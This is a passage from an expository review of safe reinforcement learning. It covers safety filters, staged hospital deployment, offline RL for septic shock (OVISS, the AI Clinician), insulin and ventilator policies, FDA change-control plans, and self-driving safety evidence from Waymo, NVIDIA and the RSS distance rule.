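More varied demonstrations fixed much of this. When 150 of the 200 demonstrations took curved or sideways paths, the first model's success with the filter rose to 65% and 75%. The filter was still necessary, because without it the retrained policy avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. A hospital that caps the dose should likewise check that its records include patients whose doctors reached the cap and had to continue treatment without giving more of the drug.

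A filter can also reduce failures while leaving more tasks unfinished. In a test from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a filter on a cloned policy cut failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%. Safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%. Another filter in the same test increased failures to 51%.

One way to limit the disturbance is to slow the policy down without changing its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) did this for robots working near people in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* and reported up to 68% better task success than with reactive methods such as barrier functions. Huang and colleagues point out that braking doesn't help if the obstacle stays on the path.

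### Training with the filter on

The other approach is to train the policy with the same filter it will have in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this does not reduce performance in the long run if the filter is ideal, meaning that it changes an action only when the action could lead out of the largest set of states that can be kept safe. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still find the best safe policy. Every policy becomes safe once it passes through the filter, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe one.

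Real filters are not ideal, but experiments mostly support the advice. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside the permitted area. Some training runs used a predictive filter and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each correction the filter made. The maximum score was 250.

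| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |

Adding a filter only after training lowered the first policy's score by 22 points. Training with the filter also reduced the share of training steps that broke a constraint from 82.8% to 0.22%. But a policy trained without the filter, using a simple penalty for breaking constraints, scored 210 once the filter was turned on, so most of the gain in score did not require training with the filter.

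The difference was larger in a game between four-legged robots, where a robot lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a policy trained with a filter won 76.5% of its games, while four policies that received the same filter only after training won between 40.5% and 53.5%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% without making it safer. Even the policy trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about 10% of games. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, did better with a simulated humanoid, which stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of its unfiltered reward. Both filters were learned, and neither has a formal guarantee.

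These policies learned by trial and error, but an offline learner can account for the filter too. Whenever the update needs the policy's next dose, the program passes that dose through the filter and uses the Q-value of the filtered dose. The hospital should evaluate the policy and filter together in the same way. This works only if the records cover the doses the filter substitutes.

### Unsafe habits that the filter hides

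The policy with the 31 in the table did well only because the filter kept correcting it. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found the same problem with a small wheeled robot. The robot learned to reach its goal while training with a filter, but drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was turned off.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give two reasons why a policy trained with a safety filter can collide once the filter is removed. When the policy proposes an action that would cause a collision and the filter steers away, the learner credits the proposed action with the good result. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain no examples of how to escape one. In their hardest setting, with three simulated robots and four obstacles, a policy trained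 with the filter and a standard algorithm collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was off.

Their first remedy is to learn from the action the robot carried out instead of the one the policy proposed. Doing this with implicit Q-learning cut collisions to 8%. They then generated artificial states close to a collision, computed the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to copy it, which cut collisions to zero. For simple dynamics, they prove that small errors don't build up. If the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than $\nu$, the safety margin $h$ never falls below $-\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ per second and an error of 5 cm per second, the robot goes at most 5 cm past the margin, however long it runs.

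Guerrier and colleagues instead gradually phased out the filter during training, and their robot then avoided the obstacle without it. This method requires letting the robot hit things, so it should be done in a simulator.

A hospital would keep its filter on, but it still needs to know what the policy would do if the filter failed. It should log the dose the policy proposed, the dose after filtering and the dose the patient received. A policy whose proposals the filter often blocks is unsafe, even if no patient has been harmed so far.

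### From silent running to authority

The hospital can then introduce the policy in stages, with the conditions for moving on and for withdrawal written down beforehand.

| Stage | Who decides | What to measure | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The doctor, who can't see the policy's choice | Missing or late inputs, disagreements, doses the filter would block | Patients unlike those in the records, or frequent blocked doses |
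| Advice | The doctor, who sees a suggestion | Acceptance rate, and outcomes with and without the system | Worse outcomes, or doctors accepting bad suggestions on practice charts |
| Limited authority | The policy, for selected patients and small dose changes | Harm, filter interventions, doctors' overrides | A preset number of harms, or any mismatch with the safety model |
| Wider authority | The policy, for more patients and larger changes | The same, separately for each patient group | The same, or a change in drugs, equipment or admissions |

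Silent running reveals broken data feeds and absurd doses at no risk to patients. It can't show whether the policy is better than the doctors, because 75% of patients in the dosing example would get a different dose from the one the policy chose.

Advice produces some of those missing results, but it brings back confounding, because doctors decide which patients get the suggested dose. It is better to choose at random which wards get the system and compare whole wards. Advice also carries some risk, because a tired doctor may accept a bad suggestion.

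In the limited-authority stage, suppose the hospital plans to treat 500 patients under the policy and will withdraw it at the sixth harm. If the true rate of harm is 0.48%, as the records suggest, the hospital has about a 4% chance of withdrawing a good policy. If the true rate is 2%, it has about a 93% chance of withdrawing the policy. At 1.2%, just over the limit, that chance is only about 55%, which is a reason to keep counting harms in the next stage.

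*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that automatically relax their risk threshold as the learner improves. In a hospital, people should decide when to relax it, using the results of the previous stage. Withdrawing a policy also requires a fallback. Doctors who haven't set a dose for a year may be out of practice, and a car can't wait for a sleeping passenger to take over, so its backup controller must be able to stop it safely.

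### How many clean trials are enough

If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that a policy harms fewer than 1% of patients therefore takes about 300 patients with no harm, and showing that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials with no failure. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 1,800 episodes across several settings without a collision, which puts the average collision rate across those settings below about one in 600 episodes.

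Good policies often fail such a test. A policy that harms 0.48% of patients has only a 24% chance of treating 300 without harming any. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the policy stays the same, so strictly speaking the count starts again if the hospital retrains it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this kind of statistics to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article about the report, gives the benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car matches this benchmark takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than the benchmark takes about 5 billion miles,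 because there have to be enough deaths to compare. Kalra and Paddock estimate that such tests generally take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

For very rare failures, developers therefore have to add other evidence, such as proofs, simulation and counts of near misses. Each depends on assumptions that the failure-free trials can only partly check.

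### Retraining on the policy's own records

Using the policy produces new records, and the hospital can train the next version on them. Researchers call this *offline-to-online learning* because the policy learns first from old data and then from its own use. The hospital can update the policy either continuously, with an update after every few patients, or in batches, with each version fixed for months. Batches suit a hospital better because it can test each version before using it.

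New records collected while the policy is in use correct the estimate of any dose it overrated, which a fixed dataset can't do. But exploration works the same way, so a hospital that plans to retrain the policy on these records is treating patients partly to learn.

How much of this is exploration depends on how much the hospital already knew. Giving everyone the low dose in the example involves little exploration, since 2,500 patients have already had it. Giving everyone a dose with only 20 records would be an experiment, even if the hospital didn't call it one. Small increases can also add up over repeated updates. If each version of the policy may go 5% above the highest dose in its records, the tenth can give 63% more than any doctor did, although no single update looked like an experiment. A fixed limit based on the original records prevents this.

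Retraining can also make the data worse. Once everyone gets the low dose, the new records can't show whether the standard dose has become the better choice for a changed mix of patients. A working filter also keeps near misses out of the new records. Ju and colleagues deal with a similar problem by storing unsafe examples separately and drawing a fixed share of each training batch from them. A hospital that keeps its old records can do the same with them.

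### Small variations with consent

The hospital could instead keep some variation on purpose by asking patients for consent and giving a random 5% of them the standard dose. If the low dose really is 4 points better, there would be two fewer successes per 1,000 patients, but no hidden factor could distort the comparison between doses. A trial with about 1,100 patients on each dose would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

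Doctors already vary their treatment, too. In the example, 500 patients got the high dose outside any organised study, and 20 of them came to harm. Planned variation could expose fewer people and produce more information. A ban on exploration can also keep doctors from finding a better treatment. If every doctor had always given the standard dose, the ward would have continued to have 400 fewer successes in every 10,000 patients than it could have had, and nobody would have known.

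The strongest objection is that the people at risk often can't consent. A patient in septic shock may be unconscious, and nobody asks the pedestrians around a test car. A small change in dose may also have a large effect on a patient who is close to collapse. Even if none of 1,100 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be nearly 3 in 1,000, so the trial could miss a rare fatal effect. If the hospital already has good evidence that the low dose is better, it is hard to justify giving anyone the standard dose just to keep the data varied.

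Some of the risk comes from poor design. Randomising each decision separately can expose most patients to a random dose at some point in a long treatment, so randomising once per patient is better. The hospital can also limit the choice to doses that the filter permits and that doctors already use.

With those limits, planned variation seems justified where doctors honestly disagree, the patient can consent, and any harm would appear early enough to reverse. Few decisions in intensive care meet all three conditions, and almost none do in an aircraft or a chemical plant, where one bad action can kill people who never consented to the risk.

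## Medical treatment: what has been shown

The drug-dosing example is a simplified version of treating septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Hospitals keep detailed records of septic shock, and nobody may try random doses on patients, so it is a good test of how much researchers can establish from records alone. They have been trying since at least 2018.

### The AI Clinician

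That year, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which sorted patients into 750 states and recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. According to *OVISS*, on the critical care review site The Bottom Line, the developers concluded that the system's treatments were better on average than the doctors'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have chosen.

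In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, pose three questions about such claims. Did the program have all the information that influenced the doctors? How many patients does the estimate actually depend on? Will the policy behave sensibly on new patients? For the AI Clinician, there was no good answer to the first question, partly because its four-hour steps could put cause and effect in the wrong order.

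*How Consistent are Clinicians?* notes that studies with clinicians suggest the recommendations of such systems are often spurious. In its own experiment, adding the doctors' actions to a model that predicts how a patient's severity will change did not significantly improve the predictions. This may explain the spurious recommendations, because a learner has little evidence for choosing a better dose if the recorded doses barely help predict what happens next.

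### One yes-or-no decision an hour

Doctors normally treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but no trial has established when they should. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), the strongest study of septic shock so far, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that decides once an hour whether to start vasopressin. This problem is much narrower than the AI Clinician's, because the rule doesn't set doses or determine when to stop the drug, but two actions are far easier to cover with data than 25.

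The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three external datasets from 227 US hospitals. The state combined facts known at the start, such as age and other illnesses, with 14 hourly measurements. Each record ran for at most 120 hours.

According to The Bottom Line, the reward gave one point for each hour survived and subtracted 20 for death. It added three points if an organ failure score improved over the next six hours, and one point each for lower lactate (a sign of poor circulation when high), blood pressure restored to 65, and a lower norepinephrine dose. The learning algorithm was fitted Q-iteration. Unlike newer, pessimistic offline methods, it did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state.

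The rule differed sharply from practice in the external datasets.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0–24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. For the held-out California patients alone, the difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

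For every hour of each external patient's record, the researchers checked whether the doctor's action matched the rule's. The result that attracted attention was that the odds of death were lower when it matched, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) after adjusting for the patient's measured condition. About 41% of these patients died in hospital. If following the rule caused the whole difference, mortality would fall to roughly 36%, or one fewer death for every 20 patients.

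### Why matching the rule is not the same as being assigned to it

That "if" is easy to miss. CHEST Physician ran the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, and *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians on reading such studies, describes the odds ratio as a projected reduction if the model had guided treatment. But nobody assigned patients to be treated by the rule. Doctors who had never heard of it happened to treat some patients as it recommended, and those patients may have differed from the others in other ways.

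Suppose that vasopressin has no effect on survival and that the rule recommends it for 2,000 patients. An attentive team treats 1,000 of them, gives antibiotics sooner, and starts vasopressin early in 500. An overstretched team treats the other 1,000 and starts vasopressin early in 250.

| Team | Deaths when care matched the rule | Deaths when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
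| Overstretched | 125 of 250 (50%) | 375 of 750 (50%) |
| All patients | 275 of 750 (37%) | 525 of 1,250 (42%) |

The odds ratio in the bottom row is 0.80, almost exactly what OVISS found, even though the drug in that row has no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, noting that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

Comfort care could have the same effect. When a family decides to stop aggressive treatment, the doctors don't add a second vasopressor. The rule may still recommend one, so the patient's death is counted among the cases where care didn't match the rule. The published list of the model's inputs doesn't include such decisions.

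The researchers tested for confounding in several ways. They reweighted the patients to correct for recorded differences. They repeated the analysis on patients who did get vasopressin at some point, as the rule recommended, and report similar results. The second check is useful because it should exclude many patients on comfort care, but it doesn't account for teams that act late.

The E-value was 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of about 1.46 with both matching and death to explain away the result. By the same formula, risk ratios of 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. Quality of care could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

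Two further checks looked for associations that should not exist. One replaced the outcome with whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, and the other replaced the rule with "start vasopressin two hours after shock begins". The odds ratios were 1.17 and 1.10, and both intervals included 1. These results are only mildly reassuring because the intervals were wide and the first check could not have detected the problem in the table, since a team's attentiveness would not affect whether its patients die in odd or even hours.

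One secondary result looks too good. Treatment that matched the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant mortality benefit and little improvement in kidney problems. An observational effect far larger than any in the trials usually indicates confounding.

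Those trials also bear on the main result. In VANISH, patients assigned to vasopressin got it within six hours of shock being recognised, and the review *Vasopressin use in septic shock* reports no mortality benefit. The rule starts the drug in 87% of patients, at a median of four hours, which isn't very different from giving it early to nearly everyone. In the rule's favour, an older trial, VASST, suggested a possible benefit in less severe shock, and neither trial tested the rule's choice of which patients to treat and when.

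### How much depended on the settings

The odds ratio also moved when the researchers changed the analysis.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals only, with features of the hospital and unit added | 0.87 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79–1.11 |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant | |
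| Equal weights in the reward | Not statistically significant | |

The last row is the most worrying, because the original weights have no obvious justification. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours scores 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. By the same arithmetic, a patient who dies after 100 hours scores 80. The way the reward is defined may also favour vasopressin, because the drug raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine, and both earn points whether or not the patient is more likely to live.

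Overlap between the rule and practice was thin too. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 of the external patients, and doctors gave it to only 2,362 of them. In just 338 cases did they start it in the hour the rule chose. Anyone quoting the study's numbers should also check them against the erratum that JAMA printed on 6 May 2025, which Lesnick cites in *AI says (A)Initiate vasopressin … now!*

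Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that randomised trials are needed before bedside use. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36% would need about 1,500 patients in each group. That is large for intensive care but feasible, and OVISS is a good reason to run such a trial, though not to change treatment now.

### Models that copy the end of treatment

Comfort care can also corrupt the policy, because a program that imitates doctors may copy their decisions to withdraw treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* calls this toxic mimicry and tests for it by altering patients' charts.

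The paper compares two models trained on the same sepsis records from Boston. MedDT imitates doctors and receives their earlier doses as input. HCT-RL combines imitation with conservative Q-learning, without access to earlier doses. MedDT did better on the usual measures, with a squared error in predicting doses of 0.0098 against 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and a fitted Q-evaluation score of 65.3 against 63.4.

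In the main test, the researchers set all lactate values in every chart to the same level and raised that level in 15 steps, changing nothing else. Guidelines recommend more intensive treatment when lactate stays high. HCT-RL increased treatment at every step, by about 10% in total. MedDT reduced it by about 15% at moderate to high levels and by less at the most extreme levels.

In a second test, blood pressure fell, first alone and then together with a rise in heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL raised the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three changed, as a doctor would. MedDT responded almost identically in both cases, and on records from a later Boston database it gave less vasopressor to the patients who looked sicker.

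A hospital should not trust a policy that behaves like this, whatever the cause. The evidence that the behavior comes from comfort care is weaker, because the records don't show which patients were receiving it. The lactate test also measured fluid and vasopressor together, so we can't tell which of them MedDT reduced. The models differ in several ways, so we don't know whether hiding the earlier doses helped. Changing one measurement by itself can also produce a combination of values that no real patient could have.

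Even so, the test takes little effort and needs no clinical trial. A hospital can run it on any policy for which guidelines specify whether the dose should rise or fall. Passing it doesn't show that patients would benefit, as the paper acknowledges.

### From one hospital to another

The paper on toxic mimicry cites a review in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed a decision to withdraw treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A model that copies these decisions would therefore learn a different policy depending on where its training data came from.

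Ordinary practice also varies between hospitals. In OVISS, doctors in the California hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while those in the Pittsburgh hospitals waited until the dose reached 0.6. Doctors gave vasopressin to 48% of the Boston patients but 20% of those in a dataset from 208 hospitals. When a policy trained on one of these groups is applied to another, the mix of patient states and earlier treatments is different. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues documented this difficulty in *Challenges with Reinforcement Learning Model Transportability for Sepsis Treatment in Emergency Care* (2025), where they applied models trained in intensive care to a different clinical setting.

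OVISS did better than most on this point because its association with mortality was consistent across the external datasets, so a quirk of one hospital's records is unlikely to explain it. Confounding still could, because hospitals everywhere have attentive teams and comfort care.

The toxic mimicry paper calls its test on the later Boston database external validation, but both databases come from the same medical centre. The paper also reports that MedDT became more sensitive to an irrelevant change on the later database, but its average sensitivity over five training runs rose only from 0.060 to 0.062.

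### Ventilators

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, presented VentAI, a policy that chooses three settings for mechanical ventilation every four hours. Its estimated score was 83.3, against 51.1 for the doctors. Like the early sepsis results, this result came entirely from old records. The policy also changed settings more often than the doctors did.

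VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, also takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the developers built the system with data from 3,002 patients, tested it on 283 from a hospital in Seoul, and tested it externally on 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic.

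This is another matching comparison. Easy patients come off the ventilator sooner, and they also need few unusual settings, so their doctors are more likely to agree with the program. Nonalgorithmic makes a similar point and adds that the larger benefit came from the smaller group. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it used the same kind of records and can have the same confounding.

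### What happened when people used the systems

No result so far compares patients randomly assigned to a learned policy with patients randomly assigned to ordinary care. VASST and VANISH were randomised, but they tested a drug rather than a learned policy.

*Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 228 critical care physicians were given six written cases, with AI information presented in three ways. The doctors' decisions moved towards the AI's advice, but the quality of those decisions did not change significantly. So a hospital that introduces a policy as advice can't assume that doctors will take the good suggestions and discard the bad ones. In the experiment, doctors improved on poor advice more easily when it was given directly and with fewer options.

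Dosing insulin is an easier problem than treating shock, because glucose responds within hours and is simple to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025), Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and found hormone disorders such as diabetes among the main areas of research. One system from this area, RL-DITR, learns from hospital records how patients respond and uses this model to choose insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested it on 16 hospital patients, whose average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L.

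All 16 patients got the system's doses, so the trial had no comparison group. Glucose often falls in hospital anyway, once staff control meals and adjust insulin every day. The trial shows that doctors could use the system on a ward, but it is too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. With no severe event in 16 patients, the true rate could still be about 17%.

The evidence is much better for automated insulin pumps, which don't depend on reinforcement learning. Engineers design the controller from a model of how glucose responds to insulin. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues randomly assigned 112 people to an automated pump and 56 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day in the automated-pump group and stayed at 59% in the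 other group.

The pump in that trial is also an example of run-time constraints in medicine. It stops or reduces insulin when it predicts low glucose. When it predicts high glucose, it can give an extra dose at most once an hour, and only 60% of the amount calculated by the standard formula. These limits restrict the dose but can't guarantee safe glucose levels, because the pump can still give unneeded insulin if the sensor reads too high.

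A learned dosing policy could operate within the same kind of limits. Such limits are harder to apply in septic shock, because both too little and too much vasopressor can kill the patient.

### Approving a policy that will change

A maker of medical software in the United States normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an approved product, and many retrained policies would count as significant changes. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

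The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce the listed changes without a new application if each version passes the agreed tests. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

For a dosing policy, a plan might allow retraining once a year on new records, with the same inputs and maximum dose. Raising the maximum or extending the policy to children would need a new application. The agreed tests matter most, because a plan that relies on fitted Q-evaluation alone would approve policies with errors that this method misses. The risk of accepting a worse policy also adds up over repeated updates, so the plan should limit the total risk across all of them.

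## Driving, aircraft and industrial plants: what has been shown

Physics predicts the motion of a car or an aircraft over the next few seconds very well, whereas nobody can calculate how a patient in shock will respond to a new dose. Vehicle developers can therefore alter recorded situations and work out the consequences, train policies by trial and error in simulation, and check each action against a reliable model.

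### Driving: from copying to simulated practice

Waymo tested pure imitation early. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, or nearly 30 million examples. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, 80 metres square, showing the road, traffic lights, route and other road users as boxes. It predicted the car's positions for the next two seconds, and a separate controller turned these into steering and braking.

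The clone handled stop signs and ordinary lanes, but it couldn't correct its own errors. In 20 simulated tests that started the car off-centre on a curve, it never recovered. In 20 tests with a parked car blocking the way, it hit that car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.

The researchers fixed much of this without putting a real car in danger. They took recorded paths, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original. Some altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers added penalties for both. For a random half of the examples, they trained on the penalties alone, without imitation. They also hid the car's past positions in half the examples to prevent the copycat problem.

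The final version recovered in all 20 curve tests. It hit the parked car in 10% of the other tests, some of which left too little time to steer around it. It also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning. It drove far better than the pure clone but predicted recorded driving less accurately.

Shifting a recorded car works because geometry shows where the car would be and what it would hit. Hospital records allow nothing similar.

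Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the policy practise in a simulator built from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

The second term rewards imitation of the human drivers, so the reward $r$ can be very simple. It subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. At 0.4 metres from another vehicle, the car loses 0.6 points per step. Imitation mostly determines how the car drives in familiar situations, and the reward mostly determines how it drives in rare ones.

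Each method was trained on the hardest 10% of the recorded scenes, and a run counted as a failure if the car collided or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
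| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination cut failures in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the best imitation method. Across all scenes, it did slightly worse than that method and covered less distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

The simulator was also crude, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy, a replayed car hit the policy's car because it was no longer where the human driver had been, whereas a real driver would often have braked.

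### What Waymo and NVIDIA do now

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two learning loops. In the first, the policy is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the traffic now reacts to the car and a second model, the critic, scores the driving. In the second, the critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them, tests the result in simulation, and releases the new version only after a safety review. This process is offline-to-online learning in batches, on a very large scale. Most of the training data used to come from human drivers, but the cars' driverless miles now far exceed the human-driven miles.

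Waymo (2026) built a simulator on Genie 3, a model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, to cover situations its cars have never encountered. The simulator generates data for cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), some experts are not convinced that generated data match reality. Their doubt is reasonable, because Waymo has little to check the simulated traffic against where its fleet has no records.

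Waymo and NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, also check the learned policy's output separately before the car acts on it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. It therefore differs from a filter with a proof, because a learned check can fail in the same unusual situation as the policy it is checking.

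NVIDIA describes a more conventional arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which one large network drives and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that this arrangement currently supports advanced driver assistance, which a human must supervise. NVIDIA uses its largest models, which reason step by step about rare situations, to train smaller models and does not run them in the car.

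Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end network is risky because a mistake on the road can't be undone. The argument is sound, though Waymo has a commercial interest in it. Regulators should ask every company that uses a safety layer how often it intervenes.

### The crash record

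By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities. The rates below are per million miles.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
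| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large. This is also a better kind of evidence than any available for sepsis, because the policy made the decisions and Waymo counted what happened.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Waymo did the analysis itself, although federal rules require it to report its crashes. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo adjusted them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for "any injury" to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. The cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The serious-injury category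 includes deaths, so the result doesn't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Establishing that would take far more miles.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of any one method, because they measure the sensors, the maps, the policy, the validation layer and the choice of roads together. The results by crash type hint at a limit of any safety layer, which is that a car has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting others. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it.

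### A distance rule, and what it assumes about other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted a standard that anyone could inspect. The best-known rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

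$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_r$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

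Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_r=6$ and $b_f=8$ m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47 metres to stop and the front car needs 25 metres, so the safe gap is 22 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS distance rules do not collide in the direction of travel. The method transfers the proof to executable code and can feed counterexamples found in simulation back into the model. But the proof assumes the front car never brakes harder than $b_f$. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops within 20 metres, and the rear car hits it at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, a gap of 40 metres is too short.

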